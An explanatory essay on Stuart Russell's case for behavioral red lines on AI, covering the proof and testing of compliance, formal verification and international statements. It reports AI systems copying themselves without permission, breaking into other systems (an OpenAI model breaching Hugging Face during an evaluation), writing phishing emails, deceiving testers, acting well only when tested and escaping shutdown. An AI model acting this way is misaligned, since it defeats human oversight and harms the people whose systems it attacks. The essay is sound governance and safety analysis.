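# Stuart Russell's case for behavioral red lines on advanced AI

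## What does Russell propose, and why not simply require AI to be safe?

A behavioral red line is a specified act that an AI system must never perform, whoever asks for it. Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants governments to draw up a list of such acts. His standard examples are an AI system copying itself without permission and breaking into other computer systems. Developers could release a system only after showing that it will not commit any act on the list. Russell proposes a list instead of simply requiring AI to be safe because he thinks nobody can yet say what that requirement means.

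Russell co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook that more than 1,500 universities use, according to Bomke's *It's time to get rid of the CEO* (2026). He founded and directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and the Indian broadcaster NDTV identifies him as president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

His research since the early 2010s has dealt with what he calls the problem of control. In the *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to a US Senate forum that December, he asks how people can "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us". A chess player loses to a better program because the program is better, and Russell thinks humanity could lose in the same way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people in every relevant mental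 ability. Such a system would not need to be conscious or malicious. If its goal is badly specified, it may resist interference, gather resources and deceive people to achieve it.

Russell argues that this is hard to prevent because developers do not understand the systems they have built. Engineers once assembled AI systems from parts they had designed, and could usually predict what a change would do. Developers now train neural networks, which are circuits with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, by repeatedly making small changes to those numbers to improve performance. Anyone with access can inspect the numbers, but nobody can tell from them why the system acts as it does. Large language models learn by imitating human writing, so they may also acquire human goals, and developers cannot tell which ones or what might activate them.

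Good performance does not show that a system is safe either. In written testimony that July, which CHAI published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), Russell described his group's work on Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. An average player could beat these programs with an unusual but legal style of play that would not have troubled a human opponent.

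By 2026 Russell was also arguing that time had run short. In *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Gardels reports that Russell distinguishes the moment when people lose control of AI from an earlier, less visible moment, when too little time remains to solve the control problem before that loss. Most of the people Russell talks to think the earlier moment has already passed. If they are right, regulators cannot wait for a finished theory of safety before writing rules.

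### Why "safe" fails as a legal test

Russell's argument to the Senate begins by placing the burden of proof on developers. He says they should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that a system is safe before releasing it, as makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants already must. In July he had also compared AI to sandwiches, which food safety experts had assured him are subject to far more rules. If a provider cannot show that its product meets the criteria, he would keep the product off the market: "If that's not possible, so be it." The alternative at the time was a set of voluntary commitments that major AI companies had announced four days before the July hearing. It listed several kinds of unacceptable behavior, but the companies promised only to "give significant attention" to them.

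Russell argues that "safe" is too hard to define for a general-purpose AI system. When Bomke interviewed him for the German newspaper Handelsblatt in January 2026, he drew a contrast with aircraft, which should not touch the ground unless you want them to. Aviation safety involves much more than that, but the rule gives engineers an event they can recognize, count and design against. A general-purpose AI system has countless uses and so countless ways of doing harm, and Russell sees little prospect of writing them all down. The same model may draft a contract, tutor a child and administer a company's servers, and a failure in one of these jobs looks nothing like a failure in another. Russell had told reporters in Hong Kong much the same a year earlier, according to Gu (2025), in *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety*: "you can't easily write down what it means to be safe."

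In his July testimony, Russell considers two ways a regulator might avoid relying on the word "safe", and rejects both. One is to ban only the systems that threaten human existence, but nobody knows how to write a criterion that identifies those systems or the earlier ones from which they would develop. The other is to prescribe an approved design, as regulators do with standard nuclear plants, but no AI design has reasonably guaranteed safety properties. Developers can improve a model's conduct after the main training with methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank the model's answers and the model learns from the rankings. Continuing the nuclear comparison, Russell said these methods "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently".

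So he asks for less. If regulators cannot demand proof of safety in general, they can at least demand proof that a system will not do certain things that are obviously unacceptable. The December statement gives these examples:

- self-replication, and intrusion into other computer systems;
- divulging classified information that bears on national security;
- defaming real people.

Much of the proposal's appeal lies in its modesty. A legislature can ban salmonella in sandwiches without defining a healthy meal. Similarly, people who disagree about what a good AI system would look like may still agree that it should not break into a hospital's computers.

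The approach also partly answers two complaints from a London technology festival where Russell spoke, which Taylor (2023) reported in *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree*. David van Weel of NATO warned that rules based on the current state of AI would be obsolete in two years. Roeland Decorte, a startup founder, said regulators would never have the expertise to know what is inside an individual algorithm. A ban on breaking into computers doesn't refer to any particular technology, so it should stay relevant longer than a rule about model size or training method. It also makes the developer responsible for explaining the algorithm, though someone in government would still have to judge the explanation.

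Developers could reply that they cannot prevent these behaviors because language models have no notion of truth and are only trying to help. Russell anticipated this reply in his spoken statement to the July hearing, *AI Regulation*, and said that it "is no excuse". Whether anyone could supply the proof he wants is a separate and harder question.

### The penalty, and what the lines leave out

Under the December statement, a system that crosses a red line should be immediately terminated and removed from the market, and its provider possibly fined. At the London festival, Russell had proposed a fine of 10% of the developer's annual revenue. He was open about wanting the penalty to frighten companies: "It puts the existential risk on the company." Gardels reports that in 2026 an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Under Russell's London proposal, OpenAI would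 have owed 10% of its revenue for that year.

For open-source models, which anyone can download and run, Russell would apply the penalty to every copy. He says this would require each copy to register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. This looks like the weakest part of the statement. A few pages earlier, he observes that users can trivially remove the safety training from open-source models, and someone who controls both the software and the machine could probably remove the shutdown code too. He mentions a hardware-based proposal for preventing the deployment of unsafe systems, and the termination rule would probably need something similar to work. The rule also doesn't specify what happens when a user modifies a copy and the modified copy crosses a red line. The fault may lie in the original model, which would justify shutting down every copy, or only in the modification.

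Russell says that staying within the red lines is necessary for safety but not sufficient, since a system that never copies itself or hacks anything can still do great harm in ways the list omits. To satisfy the rules, developers would also have to learn how to make AI systems predictable and controllable, which few of them would otherwise have a commercial reason to do. He calls this an important side effect, but much of the case for red lines depends on it. A developer who could prove that a model will never copy itself would understand the model far better than anyone does now, and could use that understanding to address harms that no list mentions.

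The first qualification fits poorly with Russell's 2026 statement to Handelsblatt that rules are effective only if compliance necessarily reduces the risk to an acceptable level. For human extinction, he put that level at probably zero. A list of necessary conditions cannot guarantee this by itself. The red lines make more sense as a first step that governments can take now, and one that forces the research needed to achieve the rest.

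### Behaviors, uses and capabilities

The most careful definition of the idea is in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, which Russell and eight other members of a forum council on AI wrote in March 2025. It separates unacceptable behaviors from unacceptable uses. A usage red line restricts what people may do with AI, as the European Union's AI Act does for AI-based video surveillance. A behavioral red line applies to the system itself, even when crossing it would help with a legitimate request. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with some independence) that is asked to find out when a colleague will be free must not switch on the colleague's webcam to check.

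The two kinds of line call for different enforcement. Governments mostly regulate human conduct by punishing violations after they happen. For technology, they can also set requirements that a product must meet before release, and Russell and his co-authors expect behavioral lines to need some of both. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an explainer on the OECD's AI policy site, treats impersonation as a forbidden use when a person directs an AI system to mimic somebody, and as a forbidden behavior when the system itself claims to be human. In the second case, the designers have to ensure that the system doesn't claim to be human even when users try to trick it into doing so.

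Companies' own safety policies mostly rely on a different tool, the capability threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes this as a level of ability beyond which a system counts as too risky. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, gives the usual form of the rule: if a model has capability X, its developer must have mitigations Y in place, and if necessary must delay deployment or further development until it does. In its example, a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, so the developer must make sure that consumers cannot easily get that help from it.

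A capability threshold thus takes effect before anything has gone wrong, even if the model has never misused the ability. A behavioral red line applies to what the model does. The model may hold every fact a weapon-maker needs, as long as it never passes them on, and a weak model that copied itself would break the rule just as a strong one would. The two can work together, with capability tests showing which models need the closest checking. But a developer who reports that its model is below some threshold has not met Russell's demand, which is about what the model will do.

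Russell and his co-authors want a red line to have three properties. It should be clear, meaning that the behavior is well defined and measurable. Violating it should be obviously unacceptable, a severe harm by the ordinary norms of society. It should also be universal, holding across contexts, countries and times. They add that if red lines are to improve safety engineering, complying with them has to be hard, "well beyond simple output filters", which only screen what a model has already produced. The research benefit from the Senate statement is therefore also a test for choosing the lines. One risk is that a developer might keep a model from copying itself by locking it in a computer with no outside connection, which would respect the line but teach nobody anything about the model.

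They offer nine candidates. AI systems must not:

1. replicate themselves;
2. break into computer systems;
3. advise on weapons of mass destruction;
4. physically attack people;
5. impersonate a human;
6. defame real persons;
7. conduct unauthorized surveillance;
8. disseminate private information;
9. discriminate.

The authors stress that they do not necessarily advocate putting any of these into law, and they admit that several fall short of their own criteria. Defamation, for example, has gray areas, and its definition varies by jurisdiction, as do the categories of people that discrimination law protects.

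### Two lines against the three properties

Self-replication ought to be easy to define because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes, such as a second copy running. The OECD explainer contrasts it with "power-seeking", which is very hard to define, since a system that asks for more computing power may only be trying to finish its work.

A ban on self-replication is hard to apply because agents now routinely start other agents. A coding agent with a large job may launch twenty more sessions of the same model, give each a piece of the work and collect the results. The World Economic Forum wording, that AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves", might forbid this ordinary product feature if read literally. Russell's own wording, in Hong Kong and again in the Handelsblatt interview, prohibits only replication *without permission*. That allows the coding agent's copies,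 but the rule then depends almost entirely on what counts as permission. The user asked for a program and may not know that twenty copies are working on it. The company that built the launch feature approved copying in general but never saw this request. If one of the twenty starts five more, only another machine has approved those five.

"Copy" also needs a clearer definition. Moving a model's trained numbers to a new machine duplicates them, but starting a new session of a model already on the server does not. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 drew a broader red line, covering new systems of similar or greater ability as well as exact copies, according to DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024).

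These difficulties don't rule out a red line. The OECD explainer suggests setting one boundary where the behavior is definitely acceptable and another where it is definitely not, then using cases to narrow the gap. Both boundaries are fairly easy to set for replication. An agent may acceptably start helpers through its operator's own launch tool, on the operator's machines, where the operator can stop them all. It is unacceptable for an agent to learn of its coming shutdown and move itself to a rented server. An agent whose owner gave it a cloud account and told it to set up whatever it needs falls somewhere in between. A workable rule would probably have to specify which human may give permission, for how many copies and on which machines.

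Once permission is defined, the other two properties mostly follow. Although copying software harms nobody in itself, unauthorized copying is unacceptable because people can no longer be sure of switching the system off, and that loss would matter as much in Beijing as in Washington. Much of the list also depends on authorization, including the lines on computer intrusion, surveillance and private information. For intrusion, at least, there are decades of legal practice in deciding who may authorize access to a computer, but there is almost none for replication.

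Advice on weapons of mass destruction shows the opposite pattern, because it is obviously unacceptable but hard to define. Hardly any government would defend an AI system that helped terrorists obtain a biological weapon. But Russell and his co-authors concede that whether a piece of advice is effective depends on what the user already knows and intends to do. A paragraph on growing bacteria may be useless to a novice, routine for a student and the one missing piece for a trained microbiologist with bad intentions. The text is the same in each case, and the system has nothing else to go on. An inspector can in principle establish whether a system replicated itself by looking at what it did, but to judge advice, the inspector would also need to know who was reading it.

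The capability threshold in the Carnegie Endowment's example avoids this problem by specifying a novice user, so testers can recruit novices and see how far they get. A behavioral red line could similarly forbid any answer that would let a novice make real progress toward a weapon. That would be measurable, but it would miss answers that help only a trained microbiologist, who is arguably more dangerous.

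### How the list has changed

Russell's examples have shifted since 2023. He always includes self-replication and almost always includes computer intrusion, though he did not mention it to Handelsblatt. His July and December 2023 testimony both included defamation and classified or secret information, but he gave neither as an example in Hong Kong in January 2025 or in the 2026 interview. In July 2023 he named help with biological weapons as grounds for removal from the market. It was missing from his short list that December, but has been one of his regular examples since 2025. Impersonating a human, which he gave Handelsblatt as a red line, first appeared in the July testimony as a person's right to know whether they are dealing with a machine.

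These were always examples, so a single omission means little. But the examples have shifted toward acts that threaten human control or many lives, and away from wrongs that courts already handle. The World Economic Forum article suggests a likely reason for dropping defamation: its meaning varies between countries, which makes it poorly suited to an international rule. The same reasoning should have counted against including advice on biological weapons, which is no easier to define. That example has stayed on the list, presumably because the harm would be so severe, so developers would have to prove that their systems don't give such advice even though nobody has quite defined it.

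## Can a developer prove that a system will never cross a line?

No developer can yet prove that a large language model will never cross a line. Proof may be within reach for systems that engineers design with proof in mind, and for lines they can define by what a computer does, such as copying a file to another machine. It seems much further off for lines that depend on what a piece of advice would help somebody do.

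Russell's demand for proof has softened a little. In December 2023 he told the Senate that regulators should require "proofs". By March 2025 he and his co-authors at the World Economic Forum were calling formal proof the "gold standard" but allowing that "other approaches are possible". A formal proof is a machine-checkable mathematical demonstration that a system has a stated property under stated assumptions. The alternative they mention is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. They also want built-in safeguards in case the argument is wrong, such as monitoring that shuts a system down when it detects a violation.

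### What testing can show

A safety case that rests only on tests needs a very large number of them to show that failures are very rare. If a model crosses a line with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean trials, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make such a run less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So a thousand clean trials show only that the failure rate is below about three in a thousand, and showing a rate below one in 100 million takes about 300 million clean trials.

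How long this testing would take depends on the length of each trial. A thousand copies of a model, each answering one short prompt a second, would finish in under four days. If each trial were an hour of work by an agent, the total would be about 34,000 years of running time. A rate of one in 100 million per trial is not especially strict, since a model that handled a billion requests a day at that rate would cross the line about ten times daily.

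Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) use a looser version of this reasoning in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper that Russell co-wrote. They infer that if a driverless car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. The 95% upper bound is actually three per million miles, and a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of covering that distance without a failure.

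Their more serious worry is that the numbers hold only if the tests resemble real use. Once other drivers get used to driverless cars, they may drive more aggressively around them. People who want a model to misbehave choose their prompts deliberately, not at random. Despite months of testing, users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release.

The assumption fails completely if a system can recognize a test. If the system behaves well whenever it detects one, 300 million clean trials measure only its behavior during tests. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that testing alone can rule this out.

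### How much risk is acceptable?

In a late 2025 interview with Whitworth for *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, Russell derived the figure of one in 100 million from nuclear safety. If people accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, he reasoned, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. AI company leaders give far higher figures for catastrophe. Whitworth lists 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google. Russell concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

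Russell's factor is too small, and correcting it strengthens his conclusion. A 10% risk is ten million times a risk of one in 100 million, and 100 million times a risk of one in a billion. Both ends of his range would be correct for a risk of one in a thousand. He may have spread the 10% over a century, which gives about 0.1% a year and makes it comparable with the annual figure for reactors, but Whitworth gives no time period for the leaders' estimates.

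A bigger weakness of the comparison is that the leaders' numbers are guesses. They also concern extinction or catastrophe, and nobody knows how much one unauthorized copy or one break-in adds to the chance of either. A regulator therefore can't use Russell's figure to set an acceptable failure rate for a particular line. In the Handelsblatt (2026) interview, he suggested a stricter level of zero, which no amount of testing could demonstrate.

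### A guarantee relative to a model

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a scheme with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the outside world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model and produces a certificate that others can audit.

The line against self-replication could apply to an agent that administers a company's servers. The world model would describe the machines, the network and what each command does to them. The specification might require that the agent's weights never end up on a machine outside an approved list. When the agent proposes a command, the verifier tries to prove that running it cannot lead to a forbidden state, and the command runs only if the proof succeeds. The guarantee can also be weaker, such as a proved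 upper limit on the probability of a violation. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from level 0 to level 10 and treats only the top three levels as giving strong enough guarantees. Automated red-teaming, in which one program searches for inputs that make another misbehave, starts at level 4.

A proof of this kind covers every input the world model allows for, including those no tester would have thought of, but not what the model omits or gets wrong. If the model leaves out a backup service that copies the company's disks to another data center every night, that copy will exist even though the proof is valid.

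The paper gives a simple bound on this risk. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety over a million steps is only 37%. Reducing the risk over those steps to one in 100 million would require an ε of about one in 100 trillion. Justifying that figure for the world model would take evidence about the real world, so the proof would still be subject to the limits of testing.

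Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that in their method these assumptions are at least written down where a regulator can challenge them. They would also monitor the system while it runs and hand control to a simpler backup if events depart from the world model.

The scheme works even if nobody understands the AI system, because the verifier only has to check what the system does. That is far more practical than explaining billions of trained numbers. But a company could comply by building an excellent gate, without doing the research on the model itself that Russell hopes red lines will force.

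### Does computability theory rule out a proof?

A well-known mathematical objection is that proving a system will never cross a line is impossible. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), explains why with the example of a program that runs another program and then does something forbidden. It does the forbidden thing only if the other program finishes. A perfect safety checker could therefore tell whether any program will ever finish, which is the halting problem, and no algorithm can solve that. Alfonseca and colleagues, to whom CSER was replying, had concluded that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligent system.

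CSER, a research center at Cambridge, replies that a developer needs to prove something about one program, not every program. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that the general problem is undecidable but show that developers can build provably aligned systems from operations already proved to be aligned.

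A checker can also return "not proved" whenever it fails to find a proof. Such a checker would reject some safe systems but never approve a dangerous one, and Rice's theorem doesn't rule it out. Russell's rule already allows safe systems to be rejected for lack of proof.

Part of CSER's reply is now out of date. Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligent machine would run arbitrary programs, and CSER answered that engineers could build one that didn't. Developers have since built coding agents that routinely write and run new programs, because customers want them to. For such an agent, it is more realistic to prove a property of the enclosure its programs run in than of the model, because the enclosure stays fixed and is much simpler.

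Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a certified system will still be safe after it next modifies itself. He accepts that verifying a fixed, finite system at one moment is possible in principle, though in the worst case the computation would be too large to carry out. In his view, only a system that has stopped evolving can remain certified.

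This seems manageable for a regulator. Each new version would need a new proof, and the system must not be able to install a version that the verifier hasn't approved. Companies that update their models often would have to pay for new proofs repeatedly, and a certificate for an open-source model would lapse once a user modified it.

### Writing "breaking in" as mathematics

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, raises the harder objection that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and the world isn't one. His best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to guarantee that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. They had no proof that the rover would land, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't crash the software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis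 that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

Self-replication and computer intrusion take place largely inside computers, so they avoid some of this trouble. Intrusion is still hard to specify. At the network level, a break-in is a series of ordinary messages, and it counts as a break-in because the machine's owner didn't authorize it. Authorization depends on contracts, job descriptions and things people said in meetings. A developer could instead prove that the agent follows a stricter rule, such as contacting only machines on a list, but that rule forbids a lot of legitimate work and still doesn't prevent every break-in.

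A proof that an AI agent will never contact a forbidden machine would not rule out phishing if the agent may send email. Russell's December 2023 statement describes an example from that year's AI summit at Bletchley Park, where a member of the UK's AI Safety Institute showed a language model writing and sending an email to a fictional Harvard student, with a link to a false login page that would capture the student's password. Dalrymple and colleagues list, as an early and achievable goal, computers that nobody can log in to without the correct credentials, but an intruder with a stolen password would have those credentials.

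Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, answered Dickson in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a world model doesn't have to be exact as long as it errs on the safe side. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature.

Dickson and Ammann disagree most concretely about viruses. Dickson argued that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body for years, when one of the most advanced simulations of 2022 simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Ammann replies that you can show a virus won't infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair would let it in. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies. She concedes that the wider defense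 system she would build on this check is beyond current abilities, but building it is a far smaller problem than simulating a human body.

More important for Russell, Ammann doesn't think the approach suits chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. She also thinks it fits poorly wherever the result depends on what individual people do. Several of the lines that Russell and his co-authors considered, including those on weapons advice, impersonation and defamation, are about language, and phishing depends on how one person reacts to an email. That leaves mostly self-replication and the more direct kinds of intrusion. Ammann also limits the approach to systems that aren't capable enough to discover and exploit new physics, so it is not a method for controlling superintelligence.

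Dickson and Ammann agree that AI will make the proving itself easier. Ammann reports that AI systems' score on one formal mathematics benchmark rose from 26% to 63% in about a year, and AI provers have since improved well beyond that. Dickson and Ammann disagree about the earlier steps. Dickson sees little sign that AI will soon produce adequate world models and specifications, while Ammann expects AI assistants to draft them and suggest counterexamples, with human experts checking the result. Dickson seems right that these steps are the bottleneck, at least for red lines. A theorem prover can establish that an agent never contacts an unlisted machine, but not that this is what "without permission" ought to mean.

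AI provers may be more useful for protecting the systems that an AI might attack. Ammann would use them to replace vulnerable software with verified versions, and cites seL4, an operating-system core with a complete formal proof. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also broadly favors using AI to write verified software, though he says this doesn't replace work on AI safety. Proving that a hospital's server resists certain attacks is probably easier than proving that no AI system will ever attempt them. But it would shift the work from the AI developer to the hospital, and Russell wants the developer to do it.

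Even a good proof applies only to the system it describes, and Dickson notes that someone using a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether it is that system. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, so a regulator would have to inspect the machines as well as read the proof.

### The lines are no longer hypothetical

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, published RepliBench, a set of tests that divides self-replication into smaller tasks, such as obtaining computing power and copying a model's weights out of a secured server. Models at the time could do many of these tasks but did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own. By February 2026 Russell was more alarmed. At a conference in Paris he described AI systems' behavior in tests as "flashing warning signals", according to The Star's *AI triggering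 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026), and raised the possibility of agents escaping human control.

AI models have already broken into computer systems outside the laboratory, at Hugging Face. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the breach in July 2026 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were behind it. Hendrix (2026) recounts in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* that, for an evaluation, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks.

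Russell's proposal requires proof before release, but these models crossed the line during testing. Closing that gap requires some guarantee about the test enclosure before the tests begin. A proof about the public version of a model might not have helped, because the tested version was deliberately set up to be more likely to hack.

### Machines with a reason to ask

Russell's preferred solution is to build AI differently from the start. In what he calls the standard model, people give a machine a fixed objective to pursue. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, but which is uncertain what they are and has to learn about them from people's behavior. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he predicts that this uncertainty will make machines "more robust, controllable, and deferential".

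Dalrymple and colleagues describe the mathematical version as a game with two players, a human and a machine. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it, so the machine does best by learning from the human.

A small example shows why such a machine would let people switch it off. Suppose it is considering an action and thinks there is a 60% chance that its owner would value the result at +10 and a 40% chance that the owner would value it at −10. Acting immediately has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If it proposes the action and lets the owner stop it, the good outcome still happens 60% of the time and the bad one never does. That raises the expected value to 6, so the machine does better by leaving the decision to the owner. Whitworth quotes Russell describing his work as a way to build systems that are "happy to be turned off".

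This suits red lines that depend on permission. A machine that isn't sure whether its operator wants twenty copies of it running has a reason to ask first. But that reason weakens as the machine grows more confident, and in the example it vanishes if the machine is certain or if the owner's judgment is poor enough. A red line is supposed to hold even when the machine is sure that crossing it would help, so the developer would still need a separate prohibition and a proof that the machine obeys it. Dalrymple and colleagues add that even unlimited data on human behavior often can't reveal the preferences behind it. Russell told Whitworth that a superintelligent and safe machine is possible, but that the route to it is long and difficult and "not the path we're following".

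In October 2026, Russell told The Information that perfect alignment between AI and people is unattainable. He was commenting on OpenAI's decision not to release a model it had planned to call GPT-6.1 Astra, because of concerns that the model's goals did not match human interests. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he regrets introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014 because it led people to think that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want. His own design is consistent with this view, since it doesn't require the machine to have that knowledge. Red lines don't require it either, since a machine can have an imperfect idea of what people want and still never copy itself without permission.

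In the same interview he returned to his comparison with aircraft and called for governments to certify AI models before release. Aircraft don't meet his gold standard, though. Dickson observes that no engineered system operating in the physical world comes with a formal proof that it won't cause harm, and regulators approve airliners based on testing and engineering analysis. This evidence is much closer to a safety case, and the approach works because engineers understand why an aircraft stays in the air.

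## How did the idea enter international statements, and what have governments done?

Behavioral red lines entered international statements through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists that Russell helped to found. More than 300 prominent people have since signed a call for governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Governments have instead mostly passed laws that ban particular uses of AI or require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Neither kind of law requires the proof that Russell wants.

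### The International Dialogues

Russell convened the first dialogue in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award in computer science, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. They met at Ditchley Park near Oxford, with CHAI as one of three partner organizations. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) contains the joint statement, which already includes most of Russell's scheme, including immediate termination of a system that crosses a red line and a demonstration to regulators beforehand that the system will not cross one. Russell had made a similar argument to the Senate in July, so he probably had a large influence on this passage, though 19 people signed the statement.

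For the most advanced models, the scientists wanted developers to make this demonstration during training as well as before release. A requirement that applied during training might have covered the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

The second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a list of red lines. Its signatories included the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The group presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. This is the organizers' own account, and expressing enthusiasm did not commit the officials to anything.

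The table sets the five lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) beside Russell's examples.

| Beijing line | Russell's nearest example | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Copying or improving itself without human approval and assistance | Self-replication without permission | What counts as an improvement |
| Unduly increasing its own power and influence | None | What is undue |
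| Substantially helping people design weapons of mass destruction, or violating the biological or chemical weapons conventions | Advice on biological weapons | How much help is substantial |
| Autonomous cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm | Breaking into computer systems | How much loss is serious |
| Consistently misleading designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines | None | How often is consistent |

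An investigator can find copying and cyberattacks in a computer's records. Identifying power seeking requires a judgment of degree, and attempts to remove that judgment have made little progress. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* offers a tentative definition that bars a system from any action that leaves it with "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". This would still cover an agent that acquires more computing power for a harmless job.

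Russell's line on computer intrusion is also stricter than the Beijing one. An AI system that broke into a hospital's network, read the patient files and left would cross his line. Under the Beijing wording, somebody would first have to decide whether the harm was equivalent to a serious financial loss.

The wording on replication, cyberattacks and deception raises a different problem because, read literally, it limits what a system is *able* to do. A model that could copy itself but never did would comply with Russell's red line and still violate the Beijing statement, and OpenAI's models have arguably already crossed the cyberattack line. The requirement for human "approval and assistance" is also odd, because a coding agent that starts twenty helpers with its user's approval has had no human assistance.

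The red line on deception is the most valuable addition to Russell's examples, because tests of all the other red lines are unreliable if a model can mislead its testers.

### What the later dialogues added

In Beijing, the scientists accepted "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs" as evidence that a system would stay within the lines. In Venice that September, they set a stricter standard in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). The statement says that testing gives only a coarse understanding of a model and cannot guarantee safety, and that developers of highly capable models should instead submit a safety case with a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community.

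They also proposed early-warning thresholds, which are levels of ability suggesting that a model may be close to crossing a red line. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing. This focuses scarce expertise on the models most likely to cause trouble, but a weaker model that somebody has set up to copy itself would get little scrutiny.

Most of the Venice material on verification concerns trust between governments. Auditors would have access to a developer's staff, systems and records. Researchers would develop ways for one state to check another's claims, including audit trails in software and mechanisms built into AI chips, and states could deny market access to those that fell short. The news site Futurism called the statement "relatively vague" about what the risks were and how they might arise. The complaint is fair for the Venice text on its own, but that text refers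 readers to the Beijing list for the red lines.

In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists discussed evidence that existing AI systems deceive their developers. They called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The fifth meeting was at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). Its main subject was people using AI to attack others. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories warned that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They mentioned loss of control over AI as one of the broader challenges ahead. Russell signed this declaration, as he had the previous four statements, but its focus differs from his usual concern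 with what a system does by itself.

### The Global Call

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* took the idea beyond scientists. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. Its four short paragraphs warn of engineered pandemics, disinformation, mass unemployment, human rights violations and the loss of meaningful human control. They urge governments to agree on red lines "with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. The organizers kept the word "extinction" out of the central message because most of the former heads of state and many organizations would not have signed. Russell signed even though he often talks about extinction.

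More than 200 individuals and 70 organizations signed the call at its launch. They included ten Nobel laureates, nine former heads of state or ministers, and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the campaign's website, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, more than 300 individuals and 90 organizations have now signed, and the signatories now also include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

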